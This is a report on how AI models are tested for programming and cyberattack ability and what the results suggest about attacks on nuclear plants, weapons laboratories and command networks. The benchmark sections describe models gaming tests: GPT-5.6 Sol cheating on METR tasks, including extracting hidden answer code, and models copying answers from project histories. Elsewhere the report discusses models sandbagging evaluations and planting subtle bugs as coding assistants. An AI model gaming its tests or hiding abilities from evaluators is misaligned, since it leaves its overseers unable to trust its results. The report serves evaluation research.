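# Tests of AI programming and cyberattack ability, and what they show about nuclear-related networks

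## The basics: how networks are attacked, and which networks are nuclear-related

AI developers, government institutes and academics test how well large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, write software and attack computer networks. These models now pass some hard hacking tests. On 1 December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that two OpenAI models had taken over a hardened simulated company network in every run they completed, as Help Net Security reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The simulated company did commercial research, so it takes several steps of inference to judge from this result whether such a model could break into the network of a reactor or a missile command. Most of those steps depend on how intrusions work and on what the network does.

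### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion usually starts from a vulnerability, which is a flaw in a system that an attacker can use. The flaw can be in code, but the US standards agency NIST, in its glossary entry *vulnerability*, also counts weaknesses in security procedures and internal controls, so a password that many employees know would qualify. An exploit is code that uses a vulnerability, or, as Brooklyn College's *Information Security* defines it, a tool that misuses one to attack a system.

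Software makers respond to vulnerabilities with patches, which remove or reduce the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability with no patch because the maker does not yet know about it, and so has had zero days to fix it. Zero-days get a lot of attention because even a careful owner has nothing to install. But attackers often don't need a zero-day, because a flaw the maker patched last month is still open on every machine whose owner has not installed the patch.

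MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour. It sorts the behaviour by goal and currently lists 15 goals for attacks on ordinary computer networks. This report groups them into five: getting in, gaining access rights, moving between machines, reaching the objective and staying unseen.

An intruder first prepares, for example by finding out what systems the organisation runs, and then gains a foothold, often one account or one machine at the edge of the network. An ordinary employee's account may give access only to that employee's mail and a few shared folders, so the intruder next tries to get higher permissions on the machine, or the usernames and passwords of people who have them. Administrators' accounts are the most useful, because administrators can change settings and read files on many machines at once.

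With greater access rights, the intruder moves from machine to machine, mapping the network along the way, until they reach one that holds or controls their target. They may then steal data by gathering it and sending it out, or cause disruption, which for MITRE means manipulating, interrupting or destroying systems and data. Intruders try to stay hidden at every stage. MITRE has separate entries for hiding among normal activity and for breaking defenders' monitoring tools.

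Each stage of an attack depends on the ones before it, so skill at one stage is not enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has an 80% chance of succeeding at each of five steps and gets one try at each. The whole attack then works about 33% of the time (0.8 multiplied by itself five times). With two independent tries per step, each step fails only 4% of the time, and the whole attack works about 82% of the time. An attacker who can keep trying is therefore much more dangerous than one who gets a single try at each step, at least until somebody notices the failed attempts.

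Where a test starts makes a similar difference. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, stresses that breaking into an organisation's network is different from being given a starting point inside it. Good results from a test that starts inside the network do not show that a model can break in.

### What an AI agent is

A language model on its own only produces text. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it acts, sees the result and acts again. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, describes agentic models as ones that can perceive, reason, plan and act on their own towards specific goals. Agents suit intrusions because nobody can write out all the steps in advance, and the result of each step determines what is worth trying next.

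The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The token budget is the amount of text the model may read and write in one attempt (a token is a word or a fragment of one), so it measures effort and cost. In the AISI test, the median run of the newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security.

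A model that fails on a small budget may succeed on a larger one, and AISI noted that better scaffolding, more budget or a human steering the agent could all improve on its results. A score therefore applies only to a particular combination of model, scaffold and budget. Passing a test is also stronger evidence of ability than failing is of inability, because someone with a better scaffold or more money might get the same model to pass.

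### Computers that run machinery

Operational technology (OT) means computers that run physical processes, as opposed to office IT. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) includes industrial control systems, building automation, transport systems and the systems that control physical access to buildings. Much of the work is done by programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that read sensors and drive pumps, valves and motors. Users can program a PLC to perform functions such as timing, counting, arithmetic and process control, according to NIST's glossary entry *programmable logic controller*.

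Many controllers work in a closed loop. For example, a controller that keeps a tank at a set level measures the level, compares it with the target, opens or closes a valve to shrink the difference, and measures again. In an open loop, the output follows fixed settings. In manual mode, people do all the controlling.

OT differs from IT mainly because its programs act directly on the physical world. NIST says that OT owners typically put integrity and availability ahead of confidentiality, with safety as the overriding priority. These priorities affect even routine maintenance. NIST advises owners to install patches quickly, but only after testing them under field conditions, so a plant that follows this advice may take longer than an office to fix a known flaw. OT was once much more isolated, with specialised hardware and its own communication protocols. As companies connected their plants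 to business systems and allowed remote access, OT came to resemble IT and lost some of that isolation.

An air gap is the physical separation of a network from the internet and other networks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2020) defines it as having no physical connection and no automated logical connection between systems. In practice, a person carries the data across. A firewall does not meet this definition because it filters traffic between networks that are still connected.

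Air-gapped sites still need patches and files from their suppliers, so some data has to cross the gap. The International Society of Automation's *The Air Gap Myth and Reality* gives the best-known example of the danger, the malicious software Stuxnet, which compromised Iran's air-gapped nuclear facilities. An air gap therefore removes the direct route into a network but leaves slower routes through people and the things they carry. It would be a particular obstacle for an AI agent on the outside, which depends on seeing the result of each action before choosing the next, because those results may arrive late or never.

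### Three kinds of nuclear-related network

Nuclear agencies, laboratories and plant operators have office and research networks. In the United States, these include the networks of the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. They carry e-mail, staff records, contracts, engineering documents and research data, like the networks of other large organisations. An intruder would mainly gain information, including passwords or technical documents that might help them try to break into a better-protected system later.

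Civil nuclear plants have control systems, which regulate the pumps, valves and turbines during normal operation, and safety systems, which shut the reactor down and keep it cool when conditions become dangerous. An intruder in the control systems might interrupt power generation or damage expensive equipment. Interference with the safety systems would be far more serious. In its guidance on operational technology in general, NIST warns that such interference could endanger human life.

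Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) covers the systems that warn of attack, inform leaders and carry orders to nuclear forces. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes the American version as a "system of systems", which by some estimates has more than 200 parts on the ground, in the air and in space. It has five functions: monitoring the situation, planning, making decisions, directing forces and managing them. An intruder might learn about plans and readiness, distort a warning, or delay a message.

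US policy is meant to rule out any nuclear launch without human decisions, including one caused by an intruder in a network. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, quote a commitment by US Strategic Command, which oversees the country's nuclear forces, to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision to use them. This is a real barrier to a machine giving the order, but it protects less against bad information, because the humans in the loop rely on what their systems show them. Mishra and Reiner give the example of Pathfinder, a program that combines data from more than 300 sensors into one picture for the command that watches for attacks on North America. They do not report any tampering with Pathfinder, but it illustrates how much of a commander's view passes through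 software.

NC3 is also hard to separate from a military's other systems. Most of the American systems support both conventional and nuclear missions, which specialists call entanglement. An intruder looking for ordinary military communications could therefore enter a nuclear system unintentionally. NC3 also varies by country, so what analysts learn about one country's systems may not hold for another's. Saltini and colleagues contrast the vast American and Russian architectures, which date from the Cold War, with a simpler Chinese one that has less old hardware to work around. India and Pakistan have more centralised arrangements with less infrastructure, which raises concerns about single points of failure.

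### Access, control and effect

A news report that hackers "breached a nuclear facility" could mean that they gained access, gained control, or caused a chosen effect. An intruder with access can reach a network and exchange data with at least one machine on it. An intruder with control also has enough rights to make the machines do what he or she wants, for example by administering the office computers or sending commands to a PLC. A chosen effect is a specific result that the intruder set out to cause, such as the theft of a certain document or the failure of a certain pump.

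An intruder with administrator rights on an office network can usually read the files he or she came for. In a plant, control of the equipment may not be enough to cause the intended physical effect. In the earlier tank example, an intruder who controls the PLC and wants the tank to overflow has to understand what the controller's data mean physically and how the rest of the process will react. Operators may also notice something odd and switch to manual mode, and a separate safety system may cut off the inflow regardless of what the PLC does.

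MITRE keeps a separate catalogue for industrial systems that reflects this difference. Two of its 12 goals are absent from the list for ordinary networks: impairing control of the physical process, and preventing safety functions and human operators from responding to a hazard. An attacker could be expert in everything on the ordinary list and still lack the engineering knowledge that these two goals require.

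Causing an unintended effect takes much less. A clumsy intruder might trip a plant without understanding it, and MITRE's definition of "impact" includes even the consequences of activity that touches an industrial system only tangentially. Operators might also shut a plant down as a precaution after finding an intruder who controlled nothing. Access can therefore be harmful even where control looks unlikely, and the harm could be especially serious with NC3, where governments may have to interpret an intrusion during a crisis.

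Several kinds of evidence bear on different parts of this problem. Developers and governments set thresholds for what would count as a dangerous capability. Researchers test models' programming, give them self-contained hacking puzzles called capture-the-flag challenges, and have them look for flaws in real software. They also build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for trying many-step attacks safely, although AISI noted in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its ranges lacked active defenders. Fewer studies involve industrial controllers, and there are records of real attacks and of past security failures at nuclear organisations. The choice of test can greatly change how capable a model appears. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, the model solved 20 of 22 small challenges at least once and averaged 59% on full attack scenarios, but it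 solved none of the hardest tasks on real software and hardware.

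## What counts as a dangerous cyber capability: Shevlane and colleagues and the thresholds since

Irregular's mixed results for GPT-6 Astra could look alarming or reassuring, depending on what counts as a dangerous capability. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to define the term in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. The 21 authors included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and research institutes. They proposed a framework for what developers should test for and how the results should affect training and release, but reported no test results of their own.

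### Extreme harm, capability and propensity

Shevlane and colleagues focused on extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic or environmental damage. They also counted severe disruption of the social or political order, including war between states. By this standard, stealing staff records from a nuclear laboratory would be serious but not extreme. An intrusion into NC3 that helped to start a war would be extreme even if it damaged no equipment.

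Shevlane and colleagues separate a model's capability (what it can do) from its propensity (what it tends to do). A model that can write a working exploit but reliably refuses to has the capability without the propensity. Researchers test capability by giving the model a task and checking whether it succeeds, and propensity by watching how it behaves across many situations, for example whether it resists shutdown or pursues goals that nobody gave it. Shevlane and colleagues expected propensity to be harder to test, because a model that behaves well in a test may not do so when it has a real opportunity to cause harm.

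Shevlane and colleagues say a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it is misaligned, meaning that it acts on goals its developer did not intend. So a developer can't dismiss a dangerous ability by pointing out that most users are honest. The developer could still release such a model, but would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence that the model will behave as intended.

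The word "enough" sets a high bar, though. According to the paper, even well-resourced terrorist groups determined to cause extreme harm often fail. But the model doesn't need every skill itself, because a user, hired workers or another AI system could supply what it lacks. The same model might therefore be enough for a skilled intelligence service but not for an amateur.

### Five abilities to look for in a test

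Shevlane and colleagues list cyber-offence as one of nine dangerous capabilities. Their definition of cyber-offence has five parts, which make a useful checklist for reading the tests in later sections.

| Ability | What it involves | What to ask about a test |
|---|---|---|
| Finding vulnerabilities | Discovering flaws in hardware, software or data | Did the model find the flaw, or did the testers point to it? |
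| Writing exploits | Writing code that uses those flaws | Did the exploit work with the target's normal protections switched on? |
| Deciding well after gaining access | Choosing effective next steps inside a system or network | Did the model have to work through a whole network, or solve one puzzle? |
| Evading detection | Avoiding both human defenders and security software while pursuing an objective | Was anybody, or any software, trying to catch it? |
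| Planting subtle bugs | Slipping flaws into code, while working as a coding assistant, for later use | Did reviewers check the code, and did they miss the flaw? |

Few tests could cover all five at once. AISI's ranges, for example, lacked active defenders, so a good result there is strong evidence about decisions inside a network but much weaker evidence about evasion. Planting bugs differs from the other abilities because the model doesn't have to break in; people have asked it for code and may install what it writes. Planted bugs could matter even for an air-gapped site, which still takes in software from its suppliers.

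The checklist also has gaps. Shevlane and colleagues list long-range planning separately from cyber-offence, although multi-step attacks depend on it, and they put gaining access to existing weapons systems under "weapons acquisition". Their definition of cyber-offence leaves out the engineering knowledge an attacker needs to cause a chosen physical effect in a plant.

Shevlane and colleagues admit several limits to testing of any kind:

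- Risk depends on the world outside the model, including new tools that somebody might later connect to it.
- Testers cannot foresee every route to harm.
- A model may have abilities that nobody has noticed. GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers showed that it performed much better when they prompted it to reason step by step. A model might also behave well on purpose during a test.
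- Some abilities emerge only in larger models, so tests on smaller ones may give no warning.
- The system of outside auditors was underdeveloped in 2023.
- People may trust the results too much.

Most of these would lead testers to miss a danger. The outside world can also lead them to overestimate one, since good defences may stop a model that looked dangerous in a laboratory.

### Arguing that a model cannot do serious harm

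Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, showed how a developer might use test results to decide whether to release a model. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and at AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute. A safety case, already used in the nuclear, aviation and rail industries, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. The template covers the simplest kind, an inability argument, in which the developer argues that the model could not do serious cyber harm even without safeguards.

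The developer starts with a broad claim and breaks it down until tests can support each piece. It first describes risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the paper's worked example, a technical non-expert uses AI to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The developer then chooses proxy tasks, which are practical to test and should correlate with the dangerous ability. The example uses two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one on finding vulnerabilities and the other on exploiting them.

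Finally, the developer measures whether AI help brings the non-expert up to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next grade of attacker. If it doesn't, and every step of the argument holds, the developer can conclude that this route to harm is not a concern. Goemans and colleagues recommend examining the easiest routes first, because a model that cannot help with those probably cannot help with harder ones. The procedure doesn't cover entirely new kinds of attack, since nobody can write a test for an attack nobody has imagined. The developer has to watch for them after release, and Goemans and colleagues concede that the harm might come faster than the developer could respond.

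The template also lists ways the argument could fail. Commercial pressure might lead evaluators to choose tasks that the model does badly on. Combined scores might not capture how skills interact. Comparisons with people might mislead, because volunteers in a study may be less motivated than real attackers. And a state might train the model further on a private collection of vulnerabilities, and so get better performance from it than the testers did. State attackers are a particular concern for nuclear-related networks because foreign governments have strong reasons to target them.

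An inability argument stops working once the model can do the tasks. The developer then has to argue that the safeguards will hold or that the model will behave well despite its abilities, which is harder to show. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

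### Yes-or-no thresholds and probabilities

Developers have also published their own thresholds, which differ enough that the same model might cross one company's but not another's. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, compared eight companies' cyber thresholds from around the start of that year. Amazon's referred to a moderately skilled attacker who finds and exploits valuable new flaws with AI help. Magic, a smaller developer, included a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's costs. Meta's included finding and exploiting flaws that would take human expert teams a month or more on average. Google's depended on "sufficient uplift", where uplift means how much better people do a task with AI help than without it.

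Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, criticise these thresholds for using words such as "significant" and "meaningful", which are open to almost any interpretation. They note that companies often don't specify whether the user is a novice or an expert. Many companies also compare a new model with earlier AI systems rather than with what people could do without AI, so risk can build up over several releases while each increase looks small. Jackson and colleagues also argue that the thresholds concentrate on spectacular new attacks and may miss steady improvement in ordinary ones, and that they treat a model just below the line as safe and one just above it as dangerous.

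Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks instead. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables in which the probability of each depends on the variables that feed into it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst gives a new model a 20% chance of being able to write expert-level exploits. The analyst thinks attackers would break into a well-protected company 30% of the time with such a model and 5% of the time with a weaker one. The overall chance of a break-in is then 10% (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05).

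Suppose the model passes a test that 90% of expert-level models and 10% of weaker ones pass. The chance that it is expert-level rises to about 69% (0.18 ÷ 0.26), and the chance of a break-in rises to about 22%. A regulator could set a limit on the chance of a break-in. The test result would then change the risk estimate, but would not by itself determine whether the model exceeds the limit.

Goemans and colleagues considered numerical risk thresholds in 2024 but decided against them, because they thought that nobody could yet evaluate such thresholds reliably and that numbers would make the field look more rigorous than it was. Jackson and colleagues accept that data on AI-enabled attacks may be sparse, and would fill the gaps with expert estimates, weighted by the experts' confidence. In the example above, the answer depends heavily on the 30% and the 5%, which a hacking benchmark doesn't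 measure. For a reactor or a missile command, those figures would probably be guesses. But a network makes the guesses visible, so other people can dispute them more easily than they could a word like "significant".

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI has announced that one of its models reached the top level of the scale in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework covers severe harm, which the company defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The human toll is lower than in Shevlane and colleagues' definition, and the financial scale is the same.

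The framework has two levels for cybersecurity. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It might do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" (fairly well-protected) targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. It reaches Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

- **Zero-days:** with tools, the model can find zero-day vulnerabilities and develop working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, in "many hardened real-world critical systems", without human intervention.
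- **Whole attacks:** the model can devise and carry out novel strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI's High threshold covers a large increase in familiar kinds of attack, while its Critical threshold is meant for a new kind of threat. OpenAI's example of a Critical threat is someone acting alone who causes a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems. The framework has a separate nuclear category, but it mainly concerns developing or acquiring nuclear and radiological weapons, so an attack on a nuclear-related network would presumably come under cybersecurity.

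A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, while one at Critical needs them even during development. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development under the framework until it has specified the safeguards required at that level.

In December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach the High level, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). It first treated a model as High in February 2026. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, a model still in development. The assessment was preliminary, and OpenAI planned to ask government agencies and independent organisations to test Astra before release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical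 cyber capabilities* (2026).

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated Astra as Critical, the first time it had given a model that rating (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections, which it now judged sufficient. It planned to offer the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In November, it gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting flaws, and released it to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

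Astra's rating appears to be based on the April 2025 version of the framework, since *Path to Astra* links to OpenAI's announcement of that version. OpenAI wrote then that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that a rewrite was under way in August 2026, but the September announcement still pointed to the old version.

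These company rules are becoming partly a matter of law. Jackson and colleagues note that California now requires developers of the most advanced models to specify measurable thresholds for catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies parts of the company's approach to California's law and the European Union's code of practice. The risks it covers include cyberattacks on critical systems.

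### Who decides that a model has crossed the line

OpenAI cannot let a model attack many critical systems to see what happens, so it relies largely on proxy tasks to judge whether a model has met a threshold. Under its framework, every covered model goes through automated tests made up of these tasks, and the company decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold. It can add "deep dives", such as attacks led by human experts or evaluations by outside organisations. An internal group of OpenAI leaders then weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership.

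Astra's rating required much of this judgement. OpenAI based it on benchmarks and on expert-led tests against a browser and an operating system, both hardened. The section on real software gives the results of those tests. Critical systems may well run such software, but success against these targets is not the same as success in "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's plain-language summary of the rating follows the zero-day condition, and the announcement describes no complete attack on a defended organisation. The rating is therefore strong evidence of the first two abilities on the checklist, finding flaws and exploiting them, but much weaker evidence of the other three.

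Benchmark test material can also leak into training data, so a high score may reflect memorization. Shevlane and colleagues anticipated this problem when they advised developers to keep some tests private. After Astra got a perfect score on one exploit benchmark, OpenAI was concerned enough about contamination to build another from more recent vulnerabilities.

Critics can therefore object that a precise-sounding label rests on vague wording and on tests that the developer chose. OpenAI's framework responds to some of this by having the company test versions of its models that rarely refuse dangerous requests, give them the best available scaffolds, and still treat any one result as a lower bound on ability. The company also uses the deep dives to check the automated tests, and promises outside evaluations where these are warranted and feasible. These measures make OpenAI less likely to underestimate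 a model, but they do less to show that the ability to attack a browser is a good proxy for the ability to attack a power station.

The question of independence is also only partly settled. In November 2026 OpenAI began hosting assessors from four outside organisations, including the research groups METR and Apollo Research. But OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the assessments' subjects as alignment, safeguards and monitoring, and doesn't mention deciding whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold.

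The usual worry about incentives is weaker, at least in Astra's case. Commercial pressure should push a company towards a lower rating, but OpenAI chose a higher one, which brought delays and tighter limits on access. That makes the rating more credible than a finding of safety from OpenAI would be, although the company may also gain from a reputation for having the most capable model.

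## Tests of programming ability

Many of the skills behind the attacks described in OpenAI's cyber thresholds are ordinary programming skills. A programmer fixing a bug in unfamiliar code has to read the code, work out why it goes wrong and keep going when the first few ideas fail. Somebody trying to exploit the same code does much the same work. Both also build small tools, such as a script that runs one check on hundreds of files. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* calls software engineering "a skillset related to cyber, but broader".

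### Fixing real bugs

*SWE-bench* (2023) introduced one of the most widely used coding tests. The test has 2,294 problems from 12 open-source projects written in the programming language Python. Each problem is based on a real issue, such as a bug report, that the project's programmers later resolved. The model receives the text of the issue and all of the project's code as it stood before the repair, and must change the code to fix the problem.

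To solve a problem, the model must write code that passes all the tests in two sets that it never sees. The old code fails the first set, which checks whether the bug has been fixed. The old code already passes the second set, which checks whether the repair has broken something else. Many problems require coordinated changes across several files. In October 2023, the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of all the problems (about 45).

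Some of the problems were unfair because the description was vague or the tests accepted only one particular solution. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems, and kept 500 as a cleaner set called SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 the best score on that set was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures came from limits in the models or flaws in the test.

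OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. The most common fault was a test that required details missing from the problem description, such as a particular name for a new function. Other tests checked for extra features that the description didn't mention. The faulty problems come to about 82, or 16% of the full set of 500. A model that works only from the descriptions might therefore struggle to score much above 84%, and the best models were already close to that.

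The second finding is contamination, which raises scores. SWE-bench takes its problems from public projects, and developers train models on public code. When OpenAI had one model question three others about the test, all three reproduced details of the official fixes or the problem descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, and in at least one case its written reasoning drew on knowledge of the project's later release notes.

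OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks had also climbed fast, from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported a similar audit, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. An outside audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, had judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

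Models must have passed some of the broken tasks, because otherwise none could have scored above about 70%. Some tests were so loose that an incomplete repair could pass. Some models also copied answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' recorded histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

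So the exact scores are unreliable, but the overall change is much too large for these faults to explain. Bad tests were not the main reason a 2023 model solved only 2% of the problems.

### Working at the command line

Terminal-Bench gives agents tasks to do through a computer's command line, where users type instructions instead of clicking. Intruders often work through the command line too, so Terminal-Bench is closer to their working conditions than SWE-bench is. Terminal-Bench 3.0 reported scores of 34.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 33.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 21.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

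Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench gave agents eight hours for every task, fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, two because the latest models always solved them. AnotherWrapper's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), a third-party tracker covering 21 models, listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 first with 70.6% on 24 November 2026. The test changed as well as the models, so the rise in scores since version 3.0 does not show that ability doubled.

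Two details from the update matter for judging attack ability. Many of the remaining errors were refusals, so the score may understate what a model can do. Token use also varies widely between models. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on its full run and Opus 5 used 6.5 billion.

### METR's time horizon

A percentage on a benchmark doesn't say how hard the tasks were. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed a more intuitive measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The research group METR has published horizons for new models ever since, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

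1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a computer can score. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.
2. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For the rest it uses estimates.
3. The model attempts each task six times in a suitable scaffold, within limits on time and tokens. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
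4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time, and reads off where the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where p is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks and published new values, which are in the first three rows below. The next three rows are from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took them from METR's data file in October, after METR had corrected a statistical mistake. The correction appears to have been small for Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon fell from 5.3 hours to 4.9.

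| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3 to 13.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3 to 60.6 hours |
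| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range |

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using the larger suite, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

The latest values are very uncertain. METR can locate a model's limit only if the model fails some tasks, and the newest models fail few. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein on the result for Opus 4.6: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". In January, only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

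Equal multiples of the time horizon may not be equal steps in difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes early progress look less impressive and recent progress look more impressive.

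A horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long an agent can run on its own. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR times are new to each task, so they take longer than somebody who already knows the project.

### How reliable is a 50% success rate?

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a critique of the Mythos Preview result, Marcus objects that 50% success is a low bar. The results for Opus 4.6 support this objection, since its horizon at 80% success is about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon. These horizons imply that b is about 0.6, which gives the model a 40% chance of completing a 24-hour task. Its 95% horizon would be around five minutes, although METR has too few suitable tasks to measure such high reliability well.

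This objection is weaker for attacks than for most jobs. A company can't use an accountant who gets the books right only half the time, but an attacker can often try again. The success rate an attacker needs depends on the consequences of a failed attempt.

Retrying has limits, though. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would help mainly with the last group. The earlier five-step example assumed that attempts were independent, but these results suggest that they often aren't.

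### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of cheating

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and got three very different results. It detected more cheating from this model than from any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

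| How METR treats cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By leaving them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The middle interval is so wide because leaving out the cheating removes all the data for several long tasks. METR relied partly on other benchmarks and the general trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals in software work. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

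METR's standard score counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring honest programming. But cheating is also evidence of attack ability, because a model that gets an answer by exploiting a bug in its test environment has found and used a flaw, as an attacker does. A test environment is usually much easier to exploit than a company network, though, so 270 hours would be a poor estimate of attack ability too.

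### Benchmarks and everyday work

Tasks in coding benchmarks are tidier and have clearer goals than real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete internal research tasks without help. The estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and the rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of models but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run them.

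METR's curve for Opus 4.6, a model from February, predicts about 70% success on a three-hour task, well above what OpenAI's agents achieved eight months later. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing.

Naam is probably right about the direction, but the size of the gap is hard to estimate. The two sets of figures cover different models, and an hour of work means something different in each. METR times newcomers, while OpenAI's tasks come from the work of researchers who know their own systems. METR's own studies support Naam's argument, since agents did worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

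In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks. The models remained weaker at judgement than at coding, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relayed an MIT Technology Review report. In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability, but METR's staff found none of the tests useful.

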